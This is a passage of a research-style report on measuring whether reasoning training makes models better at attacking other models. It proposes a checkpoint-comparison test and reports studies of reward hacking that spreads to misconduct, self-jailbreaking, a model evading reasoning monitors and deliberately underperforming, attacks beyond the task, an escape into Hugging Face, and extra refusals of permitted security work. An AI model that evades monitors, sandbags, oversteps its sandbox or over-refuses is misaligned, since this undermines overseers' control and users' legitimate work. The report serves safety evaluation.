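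Jose and Stastny replicated the main result with Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so an honest solution could not pass. They then tested it in unrelated scenarios, such as one where it could frame a colleague for a violation to gain influence. Misconduct rose as the model learned to exploit the tests, but did not rise in runs where it never learned to.

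When the model was told during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable, it still cheated on the coding problems but behaved about as well elsewhere as models that had never learned to cheat. This is probably because cheating no longer counted as breaking a rule, so the model did not learn to break rules in general. Jose and Stastny note that another replication found no measurable benefit from this method, so it may not work for every model.

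Before the coding training, they also tried to teach the model the same lesson by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented such exploits as acceptable. The model then spoke favourably of exploiting tests, but after the coding training its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not seen the documents. A model's statements about cheating can therefore be a poor predictor of how later training will affect it.

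These experiments were designed to make cheating easy to learn, and the instructions hinted at the exploits. Ordinary reasoning training includes far more problems that a model can solve honestly, and developers try to fix flawed checkers. The results show how training could increase ability and willingness together, but not how often it does.

### Self-jailbreaking after harmless training

Training can also weaken refusals without rewarding any misconduct. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, tested open models before and after training on mathematics, code or science problems. They sent the models 313 clearly harmful requests, none of which contained a jailbreak. The models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests before training and to between 60% and 95% after it.

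In many of these cases, the reasoning model produced its own justification for helping. For example, it might assume that the user had a legitimate purpose, although nothing in the request suggested one. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, and it accounted for 20–60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. The models could still recognize these requests as harmful, classifying 95–99% of them as unsafe when asked directly.

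To test whether this reasoning caused the change, the researchers paused one model after a self-jailbreaking sentence and had it write a different one. Measurements of the model's internal activity showed that the original sentences made it more inclined to comply and lowered its estimate of the harm, while the replacements had almost no effect.

The rates of 60–95% should be read with some caution, because an answer could count as harmful with a score of only about 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, a much lower threshold than Hagendorff and colleagues used. Several of the models had also learned to reason by imitating worked solutions rather than through reinforcement learning, although the problem appeared with both methods. Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on mathematics had a much smaller effect, lowering their two models' scores on a refusal test by less than eight percentage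 points. Training on harmless reasoning tasks can clearly weaken refusals, but the amount varies widely.

A developer can prevent most of the damage by adding a few safety examples to the training data. Yong and Bach retrained a 7-billion-parameter model on its 1,000 reasoning problems plus 50 examples of careful reasoning about safety. It then refused more than 95% of harmful requests and did as well as before on mathematics and science. About 37% of its safe responses still contained self-jailbreaking thoughts, but it did not act on them.

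In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the same pattern, in which a model recognises harmful intent and then overrides that judgement as it continues to reason. Their training method corrects the specific steps where this happens instead of restricting the whole chain of reasoning. They report that it balances safety and reasoning ability better than existing methods.

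### Hosted models and open weights

If a model is available only through its developer's service, the developer can add other protections to refusals. A user can repeat a request that the model refuses only some of the time, but the developer can notice the repetition, filter the answers or suspend the account. It can also correct weaknesses that appear after release. Refusal training can therefore considerably limit the use of a hosted model's attack skills, although the incidents at OpenAI and AISI show that it does not cover attacks a model starts while pursuing another goal.

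These protections disappear when people can download a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. They can run the model without filters or monitoring, and change its behaviour through further training. Yong and Bach found that training on as few as 1,000 harmless problems accidentally removed many refusals, which suggests that refusals are fragile in that situation. Removing them on purpose would probably be no harder. The 50 safety examples help only if whoever trains the model chooses to include them.

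For open models, refusals therefore do little to offset an attacker's gains in ability, so this half of premise 4 largely holds. For the strongest hosted models, refusals may mainly delay misuse until open models have similar skills. Kimi K3, whose developer planned to release its weights, finished AISI's 32-step simulated attack about three months after Mythos Preview first did, though less reliably.

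## How developers can test for transfer to attack planning

A developer can test whether reasoning training has made a model better at planning attacks by comparing the checkpoints from before and after the training. Outside researchers have mostly had to compare finished products instead. A developer that plans to make the weights public needs to know the result before release, because it loses control of the model afterward.

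### Two checkpoints, one set of targets

The developer tests two checkpoints of one model, from just before and just after reasoning training. Both learned from the same pre-training text, so both had the same chance to pick up facts about software flaws or persuasion. The earlier checkpoint may still fail because it can't use the test's tools or format its answers, which is why many models lost at chess. Giving both checkpoints the same brief instruction tuning reduces this problem. If the reasoning training included security problems, the developer also needs a copy trained without them, because a gain from direct practice is not transfer.

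Both copies should be helpful-only versions. Reasoning training can accidentally weaken refusals and later safety training can strengthen them, and either change would look like a change in ability. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, the revised version of their capability-gap paper, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) trained 22 models further to remove their refusals, then measured each model's general ability again rather than relying on the original scores.

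That precaution is sensible, because a helpful-only version can differ from the original in more than its refusals. When OpenAI asked GPT-6 Astra to predict how mutations affect a protein, the original scored 0.40 and a helpful-only version scored 0.35. On another biology test, the original scored 0.42 and the helpful-only version scored 0.45.

Both copies attack the same panel of target models, and the developer keeps the targets' versions and instructions fixed, because weaker targets in one test could make the attacker look better. The panel should include both current models and older ones that companies still use, since the capability-gap curve predicts very different success rates against the two groups.

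The targets run in simulation, and the attacker pursues harmless goals in place of harmful ones. For example, it might have to get an assistant to reveal an invented codeword, or move a dummy file on an isolated network. A program can check whether the attack succeeded, and nobody can misuse the result. As in GPT-Red's training, the test should reject attacks that depend on access no real outsider would have. A target may reveal an invented codeword more readily than it would help with a weapon, so the success rates are a poor guide to how often a harmful request would succeed.

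### Thinking time, attempts and tasks without an opponent

Developers should test each checkpoint's attacks under several limits on thinking time, such as 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 reasoning tokens. Most experiments on reasoning in attacks have varied only how long a finished model thinks. Varying the checkpoint as well separates the effect of training from the effect of longer reasoning. If the later checkpoint outperforms the earlier one only at the highest limit, the developer could reduce the risk by capping thinking time in its product.

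More reasoning doesn't always help an attacker. OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to escape a restricted environment while it worked on an ordinary coding task, and had another model monitor its written reasoning. Astra evaded the monitor more often at low reasoning effort. Longer reasoning gave it more chances to mention the escape. A developer that tests only the highest setting could therefore underestimate the risk from some attacks.

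The developer must also give both copies the same harness, number of attempts and feedback after each attempt. The developer should plot success against the number of attempts, as Wallace and colleagues do, because two attackers with equal success after one attempt can differ widely after 20.

Every attack task also needs a matching task without an opponent. Suppose the attacker has to get a codeword from an assistant that has been told to protect it, and this takes about six steps. In the matching task, the model has to find a codeword in a set of files through six steps that depend on one another. This measures ordinary planning. If only the scores on the matching tasks rise after reasoning training, the model has improved at ordinary planning but not at attacking.

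The developer should also train one copy to attack, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red. Its performance gives an upper estimate of what someone could achieve by retraining the model, although a better training method might achieve more. If, for example, the reasoning-trained copy succeeds on 31% of tasks and the attack-trained copy on 70%, the 31% figure greatly understates the risk from releasing the weights. Giving the earlier checkpoint the same attack training would show whether reasoning training makes a model easier to turn into an attacker.

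Specialised models can be better than general ones at finding security flaws. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's model for security work, found 40.3% of the flaws in a test without access to the source code, more than GPT-6 Astra did.

### The transfer ratio

The results give two gains, one on the attack tasks and one on their twins. Dividing one by the other gives a transfer ratio:

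transfer ratio = gain on attack tasks / gain on twin tasks

A ratio of 1 means that attacks improved by as many percentage points as ordinary planning did, and a ratio of 0 means that attacks did not improve.

Suppose the developer has 200 independent attack tasks, and success rises from 22% before reasoning training to 31% after it. The gain is 9 points. Its standard error, which measures how much the gain would vary by chance if the developer repeated the test with new tasks, is:

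√[(0.22 × 0.78 + 0.31 × 0.69) / 200] ≈ 0.044, or 4.4 points

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it runs from about 0.4 to 17.6 points. Reasoning training has probably made the model a better attacker, but the improvement could be negligible or very large.

Suppose that success on the 200 twin tasks rises from 40% to 55%, a gain of 15 points. The transfer ratio is 9 / 15 = 0.6. The planning gain is also uncertain, with an interval of about 5.3 to 24.7 points. Fieller's method, a standard way to calculate an interval for a ratio, accounts for both uncertainties and gives a range of 0.03 to 2.03. The result is therefore consistent with anything from almost no transfer to attacks improving twice as much as planning.

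The developer needs more tasks. The table assumes that the success rates stay the same as the number of tasks grows.

| Tasks of each kind | 95% interval for the attack gain (points) | 95% interval for the transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.4 to 17.6 | 0.03 to 2.03 |
| 800 | 4.7 to 13.3 | 0.30 to 1.04 |
| 3,200 | 6.8 to 11.2 | 0.44 to 0.79 |

Comparing the checkpoints task by task gives a more precise estimate from the same tasks. The calculation above treats the two checkpoints' results as unrelated, but tasks that are hard for one are usually hard for the other. Suppose the later checkpoint succeeds on 26 attack tasks that the earlier one failed, and fails on 8 that the earlier one completed. The gain is still 18 tasks, or 9 points, but the interval narrows to 3.4–14.6 points.

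Repeating the same tasks helps much less than adding new ones. Ten attempts at each of 20 tasks produce 200 results, but attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the 200 results contain only about as much information as results from 36 independent tasks.

A precise ratio of attack gains to planning gains would help a developer decide when to run its most expensive tests. If the developer expects the next round of reasoning training to raise planning scores by 10 points, a ratio of 0.6 predicts a 6-point rise in attack success. If the ratio could be anywhere from 0.03 to 2.03, the predicted rise could be anywhere from 0.3 to 20.3 points, which is too wide a range to guide that decision. Even a precise ratio might not hold for the next round, since transfer can change between training stages.

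### When the ratio misleads

The ratio of attack gain to planning gain is unstable when planning barely changes. If attack scores rise by 3 points, the ratio is 3 when planning scores rise by 1 point and −3 when they fall by 1 point. A developer should report the ratio only when the planning gain is clearly above zero.

The same gain in percentage points can also be a different change in the odds of success, depending on the starting score. A rise from 40% to 55% multiplies the odds by about 1.8, while a rise from 80% to 95% multiplies them by 4.75. Both 15-point gains give a ratio of 0.6 in the example. If the developer compares changes in the logarithm of the odds instead, the ratio is 0.77 with the first pair of planning scores and 0.30 with the second. Reporting the ratio in both percentage points and log odds would show how much the conclusion depends on the scale.

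GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the browser-exploit benchmark at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested, so the benchmark can't show whether more thinking time would help the model.

An attack gain can also be dangerous when the ratio is low. If planning improves by 50 points and attacks by 20, the ratio is 0.4, but the attack gain is more than twice the one in the example. The developer therefore has to publish both gains and the starting scores along with the ratio. A high ratio also doesn't prove that better planning caused the better attacks, because the same training might have improved something else that attacks need, such as the use of technical knowledge.

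### A separate rate for each pairing

An average over the panel can hide where the gain occurred. With five targets, an average gain of 9 points could mean 9 points against each target, or 45 points against one and none against the others. A 45-point gain against one older model would give its users a reason to replace it quickly. Counting a goal as achieved if any pairing succeeds hides even more than averaging does, as it did with Hagendorff and colleagues' figure of 97.14%.

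Panfilov and colleagues published a grid with a success rate for each pair of attacker and target. Each rate is the best result from four attack methods on 50 goals. With 50 goals, a measured rate of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36% to 64%, so small differences between neighbouring cells could easily be due to chance. A developer that wants to detect a moderate gain against a particular target needs hundreds of tasks for that target alone.

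### Contamination, weak elicitation and test awareness

The pre-training data for both checkpoints may have included the test tasks. Comparing the checkpoints doesn't necessarily remove the effect of this contamination, because reasoning training could make a model better at recalling or applying what was in that data. The best protection is to use new tasks, such as the 20 recently disclosed flaws used in the second version of OpenAI's browser benchmark.

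New tasks also go out of date. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts on flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The comparison is fair only if GPT-6.2's training data also ends before those disclosures.

A test can also leak its answers in less obvious ways. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, models had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some checkpoints inferred from a label in the test software that exactly one would. A reasoning-trained model may be more likely to notice such clues, which would raise its score for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested.

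Weak elicitation, meaning a failure to draw out everything a model can do, makes the score too low, often because the model refuses to answer. Astra scored 63.33% on 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, but 90.00% when OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct. Its true ability lies somewhere between the two scores, and only testing a version that doesn't refuse can narrow the range. If the later checkpoint in a transfer test refused this often and the earlier one did not, the refusals could hide most of a real gain.

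Developers can also underestimate a model by using a poor prompt or harness, so OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound. But the difference between two lower bounds can be larger or smaller than the true gain. If the developer spends months improving the harness for the newer checkpoint and a few days on the older one, it will overestimate the gain.

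Test awareness is harder to correct. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at very high reasoning effort, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At maximum effort, Astra did so in 50.6%. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to passages from its system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

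A model that recognises a test might deliberately perform badly. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When Astra was also told to hide what it was doing, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform secretly. These experiments measure how well Astra can underperform when instructed to, and are not evidence that it does so on its own.

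Awareness of being tested could also make a model attack more freely. In simulated security challenges run by AISI, Astra attacked systems outside the task in 60 of 499 samples, and in 2 of 500 when the rules more explicitly prohibited internet access. It often considered that the environment might be fake, but AISI doesn't yet know how much this influenced its actions. In a transfer test, awareness could therefore raise or lower the later checkpoint's score.

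The developer can repeat the analysis using only runs in which the model does not mention being tested, but a model may recognise a test without writing that down. The attack-trained copy is a useful check because its training rewards successful attacks, so it is less likely to underperform deliberately.

### What OpenAI measures before release

OpenAI's release tests measure how capable a finished model is, but they don't show which part of its training made it capable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the same three. Persuasion is not one of them, although OpenAI's earlier system cards for o1 and GPT-4.5 included persuasion tests.

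OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit Californian and European rules. In it, the company calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says that monitoring after release may address the risk better than testing before release. The framework defines harmful manipulation as distorting human behaviour, so the definition does not cover a model that persuades another model to break its rules.

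The framework is more specific about cyber ability, which it divides into three tiers:

| Tier | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Give help equivalent to public resources, or assist attacks that use known methods |
| 2 | Remove bottlenecks for small organisations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
| 3 | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new attacks on hardened targets from a general goal |

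Tier 3 has the same two conditions as the "Critical" level that GPT-6 Astra reached, and a model needs to meet only one of them.

OpenAI's 2025 framework has no separate tier for attacks on other models. The Decoder reports that the framework has a second group of research categories for risks OpenAI does not yet understand or measure well, including deliberate underperformance and bypassing safety mechanisms. These categories overlap with attacks on other models but mostly concern a model escaping its own developer's controls.

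OpenAI does publish detailed results on how well its models resist attack. For example, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems' security, estimated that prompt injections succeeded against Astra within 15 attempts in 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI comes closest to testing Astra as an attacker of other models in its experiments on evading monitors. In one, Astra worked on a real coding task and also had to secretly carry out an act of sabotage in a reconstruction of OpenAI's systems. It received step-by-step guidance in some runs and only the goal in others, which helps separate the ability to carry out a plan from the ability to devise one. Astra was much better than Sol at evading a monitor that saw only the model's written reasoning, particularly with guidance. A specialised monitor that also saw the model's actions caught almost every case. Because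 the experiment compares two products, it doesn't show whether reasoning training caused the difference between them.

Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025, alongside one for cyberattacks. Anthropic's October 2024 policy left out persuasion because the company thought it was too poorly understood. That policy called for assessments of cyber ability but set no formal threshold for it. Neither document had a separate category for attacks on other models. Both are more than a year old, so they are weak evidence of current policy.

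### A published comparison and its limits

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) compares two versions of GPT-5.5 on multi-step attacks. The Instant version normally reasons only briefly, but OpenAI tested it at very high reasoning effort to find its maximum ability. Instant passed 10 of 13 scenarios in a simulated network (76.9%), and the ordinary reasoning version passed 12 (92.3%).

A pass required only one success in 16 trials, so the pass rates are a weak measure of reliability. The range also had less clutter than a real network and mostly lacked defenders who could interrupt an attack. In one scenario, the network temporarily locked out an attacker that triggered too many defences. Only the reasoning version passed that scenario.

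The two versions' results differed on only two scenarios, and the reasoning version did better on both. If the versions were equally capable, two differences would both favour the same version half the time. OpenAI judged Instant significantly less capable partly because it also did worse on two other benchmarks. But the versions may also differ in size and in other training, so even a larger test of this kind would not measure transfer.

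OpenAI has since retired those two benchmarks because newer models score too highly on them. Replacing a benchmark makes sense for judging the latest model, but scores on the new tasks can't be compared with earlier models' scores on the old ones. A developer studying transfer would therefore have to run both checkpoints on the new tasks, which is possible only if it has kept the older checkpoint.

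### What outside evaluators test

Several outside organisations tested GPT-6 Astra before release. Irregular used real software and hardware without planted flaws, which makes it harder for a model to succeed by recognising a typical exercise. SecureBio tested biological knowledge and had access to a helpful-only version. AISI and Apollo Research looked for sabotage, deception and ways of evading oversight.

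These evaluators depend on the developer for time and access. Apollo had three days and could see Astra's reasoning on only two of them. AISI did not have time to finish testing how well monitors could detect misconduct in long tasks. An evaluator in this position could run the attack tasks and their twins, but could measure transfer only if the developer also supplied the checkpoint from before reasoning training.

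### What a result triggers

Before April 2025, OpenAI had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). Its current framework allows it to release a more dangerous model, but only after safeguards reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level.

The Critical finding for GPT-6 Astra led OpenAI to postpone parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. It encrypted the checkpoints, monitored all internal use that involved tools, and required an alignment test before employees could use the model widely. At launch, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work.

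GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol both reached the Critical level, although neither solved any of the 15 hardest challenges in an outside test. The results also affected ordinary users, because OpenAI made both models refuse more high-risk requests by default. Infobae reports that this left them less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work.

Governments can influence access too. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the US government's request.

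OpenAI's thresholds are based on what a model can do, so a high transfer ratio would not trigger any of these measures by itself. That is reasonable for a release decision, since an attack is equally harmful whichever stage of training made it possible. Transfer matters earlier, when a developer decides whether training on mathematics and code needs the same security precautions as training on cyberattacks.

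### What is missing from public results

Developers already use many parts of the proposed test. OpenAI reports results at different levels of reasoning effort, uses helpful-only versions of its models in biology testing, and has compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-Red in the same harness. Panfilov and colleagues publish results for each attacker and target, and recommend that developers measure how well a model can attack before releasing it.

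No developer appears to have published the test's main comparison, in which frontier checkpoints from before and after reasoning training attack the same targets. Developers also don't seem to have published twin tasks without an opponent, or any estimate of a transfer ratio. OpenAI's system cards report how often Astra resists other attackers, but not how often a helpful-only version of Astra succeeds in attacking a fixed panel of older and newer models.

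### Cost and disclosure

One objection is that the full test costs too much. If three copies of a model attack six targets at three thinking limits, with 800 tasks in each case, the test takes 43,200 runs. At 20,000 attacker tokens per run and GPT-6.2 Astra's list price of $40 per million tokens, the total is about $35,000. Allowing 25 attempts per task could raise it to about $860,000. These figures exclude the targets' computation and, more importantly, the attack training, which took a very large computing budget in GPT-Red's case.

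A developer can reduce the cost by testing in stages. It could first test the two checkpoints against one older target and one current target, then add attack training only if the results show a clear gain. A smaller model from the same family could help find faulty tasks before the expensive runs.

For attacks on networks, a shortage of suitable tasks limits testing more than money does. OpenAI's range had 13 scenarios, and Irregular's benchmark of long attacks has 10 challenges. With 13 independent tasks, the interval around the 9-point gain in the example would extend about 34 points in each direction. The proposed test is therefore practical now for attacks through conversation, because a program can generate many varied tasks. For long network attacks, evaluators would first have to build hundreds of distinct scenarios.

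The other objection is that the test reveals too much. Detailed results could direct attackers to the weakest targets, published tasks could end up in training data, and someone could steal the attack-trained copy. The test can also cause harm if a model escapes its simulation, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face.

Most of these risks come from details that outsiders don't need in order to judge transfer. A developer could publish the design, the number of tasks, and the gains and intervals for each pairing, while identifying targets only by age and general ability. It could keep prompts and transcripts private and warn the affected developers before publishing. OpenAI already withholds product names and exploit methods when it reports unpatched flaws. It has also said it will recommend security controls to outside testers who run risky evaluations.

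If the developer kept the tasks secret, outsiders would have to rely on its choice of them. An outside evaluator could hold half of the tasks and run them on both checkpoints under the developer's security controls. The copy trained to plan attacks is harder to justify, because it is dangerous to store and expensive to make. A developer that plans to release its model's weights has the strongest reason to train one anyway, since others will be able to train their own after the release.
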